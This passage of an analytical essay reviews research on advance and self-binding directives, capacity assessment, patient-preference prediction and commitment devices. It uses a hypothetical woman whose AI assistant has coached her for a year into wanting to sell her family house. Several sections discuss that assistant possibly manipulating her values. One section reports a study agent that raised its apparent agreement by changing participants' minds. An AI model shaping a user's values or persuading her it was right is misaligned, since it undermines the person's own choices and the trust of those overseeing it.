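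They criticize an older Dutch example that skipped the second step, the capacity assessment. A woman's directive authorized six weeks of compulsory detention and treatment if she showed any two of eight signs, including unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents. Many people who are well do all three in December. With an assessment, someone would at least have to ask whether her behavior indicated a loss of capacity.

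Gergel and Owen base their proposal on P's history and on earlier research. They did not test whether having such a directive would help assessors recognize mania sooner or lead them to mistake ordinary enthusiasm for it.

### Asking with the stimulator off

Doctors usually have to wait for capacity to return, but in one Dutch case they could restore it by adjusting a device. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years earlier, surgeons had placed electrodes deep in his brain, and the current from them allowed him to move. This treatment, deep brain stimulation, had now also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and lost his capacity to decide. A mood stabilizer did not help.

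Mania is a known side effect, and *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* reports that doctors can relieve it by reducing the stimulation or moving it to a different contact on the electrode. When this man's doctors changed the settings, his insight and judgment came back, but he became too disabled to leave his bed. Because no setting gave him both a clear mind and the ability to move, he could live either in a nursing home, bedridden but mentally well, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself.

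The doctors asked him to choose while he was not being stimulated, because they considered him competent in that state. He chose the stimulation and the mania that came with it. In accordance with his wishes, he was legally committed to a psychiatric hospital.

He therefore used his well periods to choose mania, while P wants to use his to arrange protection from it. Both decide, while they have capacity, what should happen when they lack it.

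Asking the patient with the stimulator off was the best option the doctors had, but he was not answering from a neutral position, because he was lying in bed, unable to move, and they were offering him movement. In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, Glannon considers whether the patient's distress about his body could have clouded his judgment, but sees no obvious sign that it did. Glannon adds that even mild depression would not by itself have removed the patient's capacity.

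Glannon also compares the choice with an advance directive. Someone who plans for Alzheimer's disease will lose capacity gradually and for good, whereas this man would lose it as soon as the current came on and could regain it when the current went off. He could not change his mind while manic, so Glannon thinks his doctors owed him an offer to stop the stimulation at some later date and ask again. If he competently refused that offer, they would have to respect his decision.

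The doctors knew which answer to follow because that patient had capacity in only one of the two states. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) considers another patient, whom stimulation turns into a very different person without making him manic. He might treat everyone badly and feel that this is who he is. Richter thinks forcing him to have the device removed would be far too intrusive, even if he had asked for that before the treatment. On this view, an earlier commitment to reverse a personality change does not bind someone who still has capacity, even when a machine caused the change.

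Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, suggest asking whether patients experience such a change as disruptive or liberating. The answer is useful, but a patient who gives it while the stimulator is on may feel liberated because of the stimulation. With a stimulator, doctors can at least ask the question with the device on and off and compare the answers.

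An assessor can choose good conditions for questioning Nadia, but cannot consult a version of her who was never coached. A month without the assistant would remove its daily influence, but it would not bring back her attachment to the house.

### Whether to test values

Suppose a doctor interviews coached Nadia for half an hour. She explains what the house is worth and what she would pay in rent. She says she once made her assistant promise never to help her sell, that she meant it, and that she now thinks she was holding on to her mother. She has considered renting the house out and does not want to be a landlord. The doctor has no grounds to find that she lacks capacity. Even if the doctor asked where her present values came from, no answer would count against her.

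Assessors have good reason not to judge people's values, since competent people are entitled to strange ones. But an assessment that ignores values can miss cases like one Richter discusses, in which someone brainwashes a decent person into doing wrong. The brainwashed person acts intentionally, on their own beliefs and desires, and could presumably pass a capacity interview. It seems wrong to treat that person's decisions as settled just because the reasoning is sound.

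A second argument for testing values is that doctors already test them without admitting it. Of the 69 physicians who thought the patient with anorexia had no capacity, 48 gave the psychopathology of anorexia as their reason. Some may have been thinking of her reasoning, but others were probably reacting to how much she wanted to be thin. If assessors had to state openly that a value was not the patient's own, the patient or her lawyer could at least dispute it.

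An assessor would then need a way to recognize an authentic value. In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) propose judging authenticity over a stretch of the person's life instead of at a single moment. They draw partly on the idea that a person's authentic values cohere. They also separate values from traits. A stimulator might, for example, make a man more impulsive without changing what he thinks is worth doing.

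Any test of this kind risks catching people who have simply changed. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert observe that almost everyone has to revise their idea of who they are at some point, for instance after a divorce or the death of a partner. A widow who sells the family home within a year and moves to Portugal has broken with her past more sharply than Nadia has. Assessors would also apply the test unevenly. Lundahl and her colleagues suspected that people call a desire inauthentic when they dislike its results, and probably no one would have called a doctor if the coaching had made Nadia fonder of her house.

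Gergel and Owen avoid much of this danger because in their model the patient supplies the standard. P has alternated between being well and being manic many times, and when he is well he says which of his convictions come with the illness, so nobody has to compare him with a normal person. But coached Nadia has been through her change only once and has not come back from it, so she cannot give such an account.

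Another objection to putting a test of values inside the capacity assessment is that someone who fails loses the right to decide. If a doctor finds that Nadia lacks capacity, somebody else decides about the house. So if the assistant had manipulated her, she would lose control of her own property because of what the assistant did. More sensibly, a court that finds undue influence cancels the transaction and leaves the person free to decide again. Doubts about how Nadia came by her values are a reason to examine the coaching and get her independent advice, but a poor reason to declare her unable to decide.

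### AI as an assessor

Researchers have begun to test how well AI systems judge capacity. The most direct study, *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026), used the records of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had referred to a hospital. A board of three specialists had examined each person and recommended full guardianship, one of several lesser measures, or no measure. The researchers turned each record into a short anonymous summary that left out the board's conclusion, then gave the summary and the relevant law to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

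Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the three models, matched the board in 86.3% of cases, and kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.73 across the three. That is respectable, but the board had recommended full guardianship for 65.8% of these people, so a program that always recommended it would have matched the board that often.

The models did worst on the category for people who ask for help themselves because age, disability or serious illness keeps them from managing their affairs. They matched the board in only about 30% of these 27 cases, and usually recommended full guardianship instead. The law requires that people in this category ask for guardianship, but the summaries did not mention whether they had, so the models lacked a decisive fact. Aydogan and colleagues think this explains only part of the problem, and that the models also gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people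 still had. This error is serious because full guardianship takes away the most freedom, and these people could have kept some of it.

The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. A larger limitation is that they relied on written findings from specialists who had already examined each person. Those findings included whether insight and judgment were impaired, so most of the work of assessing capacity was already done. The study also measured agreement with a medical board, whose recommendations can be wrong.

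*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* uses a task closer to an interview. Ten models read transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews and rated 100 items, mostly symptoms, while 108 early-career clinicians rated the full recordings. For the manic patient, GPT-5.1 matched an expert panel on 76% of items, and the clinicians averaged 68%. The clinicians tended to see symptoms that were not there, whereas the models more often marked items as impossible to judge. Recognizing mania helps an assessor, but a person with symptoms can still have capacity.

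AI might help most by finding people whom nobody has assessed. *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients* describes a screening method developed on the records of 51,195 emergency patients aged 65 or over. The method estimates each patient's risk of impaired capacity from information available on arrival, such as vital signs and a language model's classification of the main complaint. Clinicians reviewed 2,000 of the patients to provide a standard for comparison, and they too were uncertain about some.

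### Why the coach should not be the only assessor

Aydogan and colleagues opened a new session for every case, so that no earlier conversation could affect the answer. Nadia's assistant has talked with her for a year and helped form the views it would now have to assess.

An assessor checks whether a person can give reasons that make sense. If Nadia says she was holding on to her mother, and the assistant suggested that idea to her in March, the assistant is likely to rate her explanation highly, since it would be assessing its own idea. An outsider might ask where she got the idea and whether anyone had ever put the opposite view to her.

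In assessing her capacity, the assistant would also be judging its own conduct or its own powers. Finding that she has capacity clears the way for a sale that its own coaching led to, while finding that she lacks it gives the assistant authority to refuse her. Its maker may also have money at stake.

Asking the assistant twice would not help much. When Aydogan and colleagues repeated all 234 cases about a month later, each model gave the same answer at least 94% of the time, presumably repeating most of its mistakes. A different company's model would be more independent, since it has no history with Nadia. But all three models tested had the same weakness in cases where people kept some ability, so a second AI might repeat the first one's mistake.

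The assistant could still provide valuable evidence. It may know that Nadia has been writing to it at four in the morning since Sunday, which a doctor meeting her for half an hour would not know, and it could alert someone before her family notices. For the year of coaching, it can provide a record of what she said about the house each month. With her permission, an independent assessor should see those records in full, including the assistant's side of the conversations, because a summary by the assistant could leave out the remarks that changed her mind.

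## Surveys and prediction studies of what people want honored

P wants his doctors to overrule him once he becomes manic, and most people with bipolar disorder who answered a large British survey think such an arrangement is a good idea. They are well placed to judge, since many of them have been severely ill, recovered and had to live with what they did while ill.

### People who have lost control before

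The charity Bipolar UK sent the survey to its mailing list in late 2017. One question was whether people should be able to have their care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Gergel and colleagues report that, of 932 people with a diagnosis, 719 (77%) answered definitely or probably yes, 120 (13%) were undecided and 90 (10%) answered no. Experience of compulsory treatment did not seem to reduce support. Among the 565 people whose written reasons the researchers analyzed, 85% of the 193 whom doctors had detained at some point were in favor, compared with 80% of the rest.

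Nearly nine in ten supporters gave as a reason that illness distorts their thinking. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as making sure they got treatment. One respondent described suicidal thoughts that return in every episode, when "I am convinced they are my true desires". Schelling wondered whether a patient's nighttime plea to die might be as authentic as the same patient's relief at midday. This respondent remembers both states and wants others to honor the preferences held while well.

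The opponents were more divided. About half had practical worries, such as that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the plan. Forty percent argued that what they think while ill is valid too. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoys mania, gets a lot done during it and does far more damage when depressed, but expected a psychiatrist to press for a directive that covered both mania and depression.

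Most respondents described losing their judgment as a clear break, and only a dozen worried that doctors might act before it had happened. This is hard to reconcile with Gergel and Owen's account, in which capacity fades gradually and a person can seem fine for days. People may remember the peak of an episode better than its first week, when a directive would help most.

The survey has other weaknesses. Only about 6% of the people on the mailing list completed it, and those who gave reasons were mostly well-educated white British women. The question also began by telling respondents that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Respondents were probably well when they filled in the form, so it mostly collected the opinions of the self who does the binding. They have at least experienced being unwell, though, and some who opposed self-binding argued on behalf of the unwell self.

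*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* draws on 17 interviews in Germany with relatives, professionals and people with bipolar disorder, and on a focus group of five researchers. Participants hoped that directives would give patients more control, get them help earlier, and reduce the use of force or make it easier to accept. They also hoped directives would relieve relatives of hard decisions, improve relations with clinicians and make clinicians surer of what to do. They feared mistakes about capacity, wrong or unclear instructions, misuse that led to more force, damaged trust when staff ignored a directive, and clinicians who followed one without thinking.

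One participant, asked how compulsory treatment would feel if it rested on a directive, answered, "I wanted to be tied up, so to speak". But patients and relatives in that study were more comfortable with early hospital admission than with early forced medication. If they rank intrusions this way, an assistant that declines to contact an estate agent should trouble them less than either. German law does not allow self-binding, so participants were describing expectations rather than experience.

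Scholten and colleagues compared these interviews with research from the Netherlands and Britain and found much the same hopes and fears. People in all three countries also worried that nobody could find the directive in a crisis, or that the right hospital would have no bed. An assistant that already holds Nadia's instruction avoids the first problem. The comparison also suggests that a relative can use a directive without force, by showing the patient what she wrote and persuading her to go to hospital. Nadia's assistant could likewise begin by showing her the old instruction and her reasons for it.

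Hardly anyone in the three countries worried that the earlier and later selves might be different people. This is some evidence that the problem does not arise in practice for bipolar disorder, where the old outlook returns after each episode, but it is not evidence about dementia or a year of coaching, where it may never return.

### How long wishes last

For those cases, it matters how often people's wishes change without anyone noticing. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim on wishes about care at the end of life. Most patients wanted the same things over time, even when their health changed, but about 30% changed their wishes unpredictably. Someone who signs a directive today will therefore probably still agree with it in a few years, but she cannot be sure. Researchers can measure this only in people who can still answer,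 so we can infer little from the figure about what patients with advanced dementia would want.

Some of these changes may come from bad forecasts. Healthy people tend to expect illness and disability to make them unhappier than people with those conditions report being, partly because they don't foresee how far they will adapt. Dresser's objection to directives rests on a similar point, that people revise their idea of a tolerable life once they are ill. Even people who try hard to imagine a future illness can struggle to do so. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026), people in Singapore decided whether they would want resuscitation in various imaginary conditions, and one complained, "I don't know how much suffering I'm supposed to be in".

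A mistaken forecast undermines a commitment only if the commitment was based on it. If Nadia said "never" because she was sure she would be miserable anywhere else, a few happy months in a rented flat would be a reason to drop the instruction.

### Moral change and noise

An assistant that notices Nadia contradicting herself also has to work out whether she has changed her mind or just given a different answer that day. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this by showing people pairs of imaginary patients and asking which should get the only available kidney. Each patient came with eight facts, such as how many children they had, how much they used to drink and how long they had been waiting. A session had 60 pairs, and people did up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered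 so that people would not recognize them.

The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when the choice was harder. People who took more of the eight facts into account or thought for longer were also somewhat less consistent, so carelessness cannot fully explain the changes.

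It is much harder to say how many of them changed their moral views. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how well that person's models agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew. The researchers then split the participants at the median on two measures: how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and how much their models agreed. On both measures, 153 people were in the unstable half and 147 were in the stable half. The other 104 were in the stable half on one measure and the unstable half on the other. But a median split labels about half of any group unstable, even if its members change very little, so 153 is not a count of people whose moral views changed.

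The patterns of change were also ambiguous. Some people relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, either because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were getting tired. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each fact, and may have been judging every case afresh or clicking more or less at random. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons, because even a long record of choices does not reveal why someone changed.

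This affects how much weight an assistant should give a single request. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Nadia has really changed her mind about the house. If she has, she will ask to sell on 90% of the occasions when the subject comes up, and if she hasn't, she will still ask on 15% of them. One request then raises the chance of a real change from 10% to 40%, and three in a row raise it to 96%. The assistant therefore has good reason to ask again before helping with anything irreversible, provided the occasions are far enough apart, since three requests during one manic week would be little more evidence than one.

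Selling a house is a bigger step than choosing between strangers on a screen, so Nadia's requests are probably less noisy than these answers. The study also lasted only days, too short for the kind of change a year of coaching might cause. Asking Nadia again would not correct for the effect of the coaching, since once coached she would give the same answer every time.

### How well relatives guess

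If a patient can no longer say what she wants and left no directive, someone else, usually a close relative, has to work out what she would have wanted. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review which found that these surrogates are wrong in about a third of cases. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be wrong half the time, so knowing the patient well helps less than most families would expect. Researchers usually test this by giving the patient and the relative the same imaginary scenario while the patient can still answer, and comparing their answers.

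Patients may care about more than whether a decision made for them is the right one. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* pools four studies in which an average of 54% of patients preferred that a surrogate decide for them. The results varied so much that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 90%, mainly because one study found only 2%. A patient who wants her daughter to decide may care more about who makes the choice than about whether it matches what she would have chosen. One of Sim's participants, a widow, knew that resuscitation seldom works but would accept it in most situations because she wanted her children to know that they had tried.

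### A model of the patient

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a statistical method that the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey a large number of people about their backgrounds, their values and the treatment they would want in various situations. When a patient lost capacity, a program would use the answers of people like her to estimate what she would want.

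Critics objected that this treats a patient as a member of a group and takes no account of her own reasons, even if the program is usually right. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a version that would further train a language model on what the patient herself had written or said, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. Developers could give the medical material more weight by training the model on it more times than on, say, her shopping history.

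Earp and colleagues give the example of S, a 26-year-old woman in a vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her through a tube. The older kind of program might report that most women of her age and background would refuse. A model trained on her own writing might predict that she, unusually, would accept. Earp and colleagues would also have the model estimate how sure she would be and how much say she would want her family to have.

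In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer the many objections to the proposal. Some critics doubt that language models are reliable enough, because small changes in the wording of a question can change the answer. Others worry about privacy, cost, whether social media posts show what people value, and the effect on families when a machine's predictions are presented as more reliable than their own knowledge of the patient. The article's reply to most of these objections is that better design and testing may help, and that human surrogates are inconsistent too.

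A deeper problem is that the patient cannot confirm the prediction when doctors need it, and if they stop treatment she never will. Even if she recovers, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before she fell ill, because the illness may have changed her. Earp and colleagues accept this, but point out that it applies to every method, including asking her husband. They suggest testing predictors on people who still have capacity, as researchers do to test how well relatives predict a patient's wishes.

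*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if a patient has left clear evidence about the treatment in question, her family can use it without a model, and if she has not, a model has little to learn from. This argument is less persuasive when the evidence is scattered across twenty years of emails that no relative has time to read. Researchers can test whether ordinary writing contains such evidence.

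### Tests of prediction

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) is the closest test so far. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used the kind of data found in medical records, and a third included more information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the people's own partners, and the best was right about 71% of the time. That would improve on many families' predictions but still be wrong for nearly three people in ten. None of the models learned from emails or diaries, so the personalized predictor that Earp and colleagues have in mind remains untested.

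*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) came closer to testing whether a person's own words help a model predict their answers. An AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking for stories from their lives and following up on what they wrote. The participants then answered 25 questions about everyday moral dilemmas, most with three to five possible answers. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, correctly predicted 40.0% of the answers when given the person's interview and 39.2% when given no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants would have been right 40.7% of the time.

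The interviews made the model much better at guessing people's personality types, but they did not contain what it needed to predict decisions. Su and colleagues had another AI review the errors, and it found that in 85% of them nothing in the transcript favored the person's actual choice over the alternatives. A newer model would probably use the transcripts better, but it could not supply the missing evidence. This supports the dilemma about personalized predictors. Nadia's assistant might correctly describe her as sentimental, stubborn and close to her brother, but still be unable to predict what she would want done with the house.

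Records of similar choices are more informative than life stories. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 examples of a person's decisions about kidney patients, and the models barely improved at predicting that person's other decisions. A small conventional program trained on the same 20 examples was right about 82% of the time, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use. But Nadia has no comparable record of decisions about selling family houses.

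A predictor's output also depends on which period of someone's life it learns from. Suppose the assistant has kept three years of Nadia's messages, and she was coached during the third. A model trained on the first two years would predict her earlier answer, "never", while a model trained on the third would predict that she wants to sell. Even if both were perfectly accurate, the assistant would still have to decide which to follow. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude old posts that no longer reflect their values. This is a sensible protection for most patients, but after the coaching Nadia could use it to remove the evidence of her earlier attachment.

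### An agent that learns to speak for someone

Sim and her colleagues asked 15 people to imagine an AI speaking for them, and found that they tended to want something less clear-cut than substituted judgment, which looks for the answer the earlier self would have given. The participants were all over 40, and most had seen a serious illness up close. Each told an AI agent about their values, their goals for care and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each, they first decided whether they would want resuscitation, and then the agent gave its recommendation and reasons. Their feedback went into the agent's instructions for the next round.

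Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions (87%). In nine of those 65, the person had first chosen the opposite of what the agent recommended, then changed their mind. The agent's recommendation matched the person's first choice in only 56 decisions (75%), so part of its apparent accuracy came from changing the minds of the people it was supposed to represent.

Sim and colleagues treat this influence as partly a benefit, and some participants did too. One was grateful to the agent for finding words for feelings she could not express. Another meant it as praise when she said, "I felt the bot was training me", because its questions helped her think of the right things to tell it. The people who changed their answers, nine at most, may have had good reasons to. But a developer who measured such an agent only by how often users end up agreeing with it would reward persuasion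 as much as understanding. One participant already found the agent "very agreeable" and wished it would challenge him.

The participants wanted the agent to record their wishes before a crisis or illness could impair their judgment. One man remembered panicking in his mother's last hours and telling the doctors the opposite of what she had asked for. Some hoped an agent would defend their recorded wishes against relatives, but others insisted that a doctor or family member should have the final say. All of them could still make their own decisions when they spoke, so none could say how the arrangement would look to them as patients, when they might no longer agree with what they had recorded.

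Participants also expected their wishes to change. They thought parents of young children would accept more treatment to stay alive than people whose children had grown up, and that money might matter at one age but not at another. One woman liked the idea of a "buddy" that would keep up with her as she grew older, but she worried about an agent that never stopped learning and preferred the stability of a legal document.

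If Nadia were heading for dementia, the assistant could update its record of her wishes until she lost capacity and then stop. With the coaching, she never loses capacity, so there is no such point to stop, and every update comes from someone the assistant has been influencing. It could at least keep each version with its date instead of overwriting the last one.

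## Trials of holding people to their commitments

Most people with bipolar disorder in the British survey liked the idea of a care plan that applies even after they stop agreeing with it, but they could be wrong about how well it would work. Researchers can test this by offering such a plan to randomly chosen people and comparing their outcomes with those of people who weren't offered one.

### Crisis plans and psychiatric directives

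Psychiatric researchers have mostly tested psychiatric advance directives, which set out the treatment a person wants in a future crisis, and joint crisis plans, in which the patient works out these wishes with the clinical team. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a patient can revoke either document during the crisis, which a self-binding directive is meant to prevent.

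Few people write a psychiatric advance directive without help. In *Facilitated psychiatric advance directives*, Swanson, Swartz and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 469 Americans with severe mental illness to either a session with a facilitator or written information and a referral. In the facilitator group, 61% completed a directive or named someone to decide for them, compared with 3% in the other group.

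Three later trials followed people long enough to count hospital admissions. *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment* (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of joint crisis plans in England. *Randomised Controlled Trial of Joint Crisis Plans to Reduce Compulsory Treatment* (Barrett, Waheed and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial's two planning meetings, run by a nurse from outside the patient's team. At the first, the patient saw a list of things a plan might include, and at the second the patient, a psychiatrist and a care coordinator settled the contents. *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* (Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues, 2014) compares plans that Dutch patients made with a clinician with plans made with a patient advocate. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory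 Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a French trial that offered patients help with their directives from peer workers, who had been through mental illness themselves.

| Trial | People | Follow-up | Completed a plan | Compulsory admission, plan offered | Compulsory admission, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornicroft and colleagues | 569 | 18 months | 77% | 18% | 20% |
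| Ruchlewska and colleagues, with an advocate | 212 in all | 18 months | 70% | 16% by court order, 17% as an emergency | 26% by court order, 19% as an emergency |
| Ruchlewska and colleagues, with a clinician | (same trial) | 18 months | 57% | 10% by court order, 10% as an emergency | (same group) |
| Tinland and colleagues | 394 | 12 months | 55% | 27% | 40% |

The admission figures include people who were offered a plan and never finished one. The English trial found no significant effect on compulsory admission. The Dutch trial found a significant effect only on court-ordered admissions. Its control group had already had more of those before the trial began, but the clinicians' plans still did better after the researchers adjusted for earlier admissions. Tinland and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of five earlier trials in which crisis planning reduced the risk of compulsory admission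 by a quarter. That result is no longer statistically significant when one trial that lost a third of its intervention group is excluded.

The French trial found a significant drop in compulsory admissions overall, but it is doubtful that the drop came from holding people to their directives. Only 29 people in the directive group used theirs in a crisis, and the directive was followed in 22 cases. At the control group's rate, about 78 people in the directive group would have had a compulsory admission, and 53 did. Even if following the directive had prevented a compulsory admission in all 22 cases, that would not quite account for the difference of 25. The margin of error is wide, so the true effect may be smaller than 25. The trial also tested the directive and the peer worker together, so the drop cannot be attributed to the directive alone.

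About as many people were admitted to hospital in the directive group (70) as in the control group (79). All 79 in the control group had at least one compulsory admission, whereas 17 of the 70 in the directive group were admitted only voluntarily. Writing down their wishes with someone who had been through a similar experience may have made some people more willing to go into hospital, in which case nobody had to overrule them.

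The contents of the English plans support the same conclusion. Henderson, Farrelly and colleagues (2017), in *Informed, advance refusals of treatment by people with severe mental illness*, found that 45% of 221 completed plans refused some treatment, compared with 2.4% of routine care plans. Most refusals concerned particular drugs, injections or electroconvulsive therapy. Ten people refused hospital admission, but seven of them qualified the refusal, for example by accepting admission as a last resort. These patients were mainly trying to limit what their doctors could do, though the doctors could override the refusals under the Mental Health Act.

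P wants a directive that gets him treated against his will, and sooner. Such a directive might well lead to more compulsory admissions, or to the same number at an earlier stage, so a trial that counted a fall in compulsory admissions as success could record the directive as a failure. A trial would be fairer to him if it also counted what he lost in each episode, such as money, friends and furniture.

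The outcomes of the three trials don't show whether patients were later glad or sorry that staff had followed their plans. The closest outcomes are opinions about care. In the English trial, patients offered a plan reported slightly better relationships with their clinicians but felt no less coerced. In the French trial, patients offered a directive scored higher on recovery and empowerment, although about a third of all participants missed the final interview. *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, a systematic review, describes another study by Swanson's group in which people with a facilitated directive experienced less coercion. The study's measure of coercion included handcuffs, seclusion and forced medication.

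### Plans that staff ignore

An earlier English trial of joint crisis plans had much more promising results. Barrett and colleagues report that 13% of the plan group were detained or treated under the Mental Health Act, against 27% of the control group. *Advance decision-making in mental health* suggests that the results differed because clinicians were more involved in the earlier trial. Most of the local teams knew the senior nurse who helped write the plans, and most clinicians took part. In the larger trial, the facilitators were strangers to the teams and many clinicians took little part. Thornicroft and colleagues also say that some sites did not fully carry out the plans.

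*Preference-based crisis care is an infrastructure problem* argues that such trials cannot show whether a plan was useless or was good but poorly delivered. This is fair to say of the English trial, but the same defense could be made after almost any disappointing result, and clinicians in ordinary hospitals may also be too busy to deliver a plan properly. According to *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record*, psychiatric directives are still not a routine part of care, partly because staff cannot access them in a crisis.

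An assistant that controls Nadia's payments can refuse a payment on its own, but a plan that also relied on her bank or psychiatrist would need their cooperation.

### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

Economists have tested more binding commitments involving property. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer 710 of its current and former clients a savings account that stayed locked until a date or balance the client had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so its main attraction was the lock. Of these clients, 202 (28%) opened an account. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the control group.

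*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a harsher bond. Smokers in the Philippines could pay their own money into an account for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered the account signed up. The pass rate among everyone offered it was 3 percentage points higher than in the control group. If the offer helped only those who signed up, it raised their pass rate by about 27 points (3 divided by 0.11).

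Most people turned down both bonds, and those who accepted were probably unusual. They knew they had a problem and wanted to solve it enough to risk their own money. The trials therefore give little reason to bind people who have not asked for it, or to make a binding setting the default in an AI assistant.

The smokers also took a surprise test at twelve months, when no deposit was at stake, and the difference between the groups was still there. Some of the people who had quit may simply have stopped craving cigarettes, but the result fits the idea that the contract had helped them do something they still wanted to do. Smokers who signed and failed ended up poorer and still smoking, and we can't tell from urine tests or bank balances whether they regretted signing.

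The savings account is the closest match in these trials to Nadia's instruction about the house, because the saver authorizes a bank to refuse her access to her own money. But the saver chooses when she gets access again, whereas Nadia said "never" and so set no end date.

### Bonds that people escape or abandon

People can use blocking software to commit themselves many times a day, so it is a good way to study what they do when a commitment becomes annoying. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) discusses two existing products. Apple's Screen Time sets a limit that users can dismiss with a tap, and they often do. Freedom, a computer program, blocks websites with no override, and tools this strict often frustrate people until they stop using them. Earlier research found that stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, for as long as people tolerate them.

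HabitLab, an earlier system that Lukoff and colleagues discuss, offered users interventions of varying difficulty. People tended to start with difficult ones and gradually move to easier ones, while still hoping to return to the difficult ones. They could weaken a commitment without ever deciding to give it up. An assistant that let Nadia soften her instruction a little at a time might allow her to do the same.

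SwitchTube, a phone app for watching YouTube videos, was an attempt to find a middle way. Forty-six Americans who wanted to change their viewing habits used three versions of it for a week each. Explore opened with recommended videos and automatically played another when one ended. Focus opened with a search bar, hid recommendations unless the user turned them on, and stopped after each video. Switch let people move between the two at any time. Participants rated each session from 1 to 7 after using the app.

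| Median across participants | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Fit with personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes in the app per week | 117 | 145 | 107 |

Focus and Switch scored significantly higher than Explore on all three ratings. Switch beat Focus significantly only on satisfaction. People changed modes a median of 8.5 times during the Switch week, often because they wanted to search for one thing without distraction and then look around. Lukoff and colleagues think Switch worked, despite having almost no force, because it kept temptation out of sight at the start.

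The comparison favored Switch in one respect, because everyone used it last, after a week's practice with each mode. It also put Explore at a disadvantage, because the researchers added the word "viral" to every search to make the results more distracting. The participants had little to lose if a commitment failed. A commitment that fails one evening in ten still protects the other nine, but a single failure is enough for someone to sell their house. A commitment as easy to escape as SwitchTube's would not protect Nadia in a manic episode.

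If a bond is so strict that the assistant refuses to discuss the house at all, Nadia can cancel her subscription and ask another assistant that doesn't have her instruction. She would then lose the delay, the record of what she used to want, and any chance of being asked why she changed her mind. A two-month wait with a review might hold her longer than a flat refusal, because she would have less reason to leave.

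### An AI assistant that nudges

Language models can make commitment devices more selective. For *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 computer users before building an assistant. One user had turned off a blocking program to study on YouTube and then got distracted. The assistant asks what the user intends to do, follows up with a couple of questions, and checks the screen every two seconds. If the user seems to have drifted from the task, it shows a polite message that they can dismiss.

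A three-week trial with 22 people compared the assistant with a simple reminder and with software that only recorded activity. Participants were off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with the reminder. A language model made these estimates, so they may share some of the assistant's mistakes about what counts as a distraction. Participants' own ratings of how well they had kept to their intentions also favored the assistant, but by less, at 4.44 compared with 4.23 for the reminder. Some complained about the number of messages and about false alarms.

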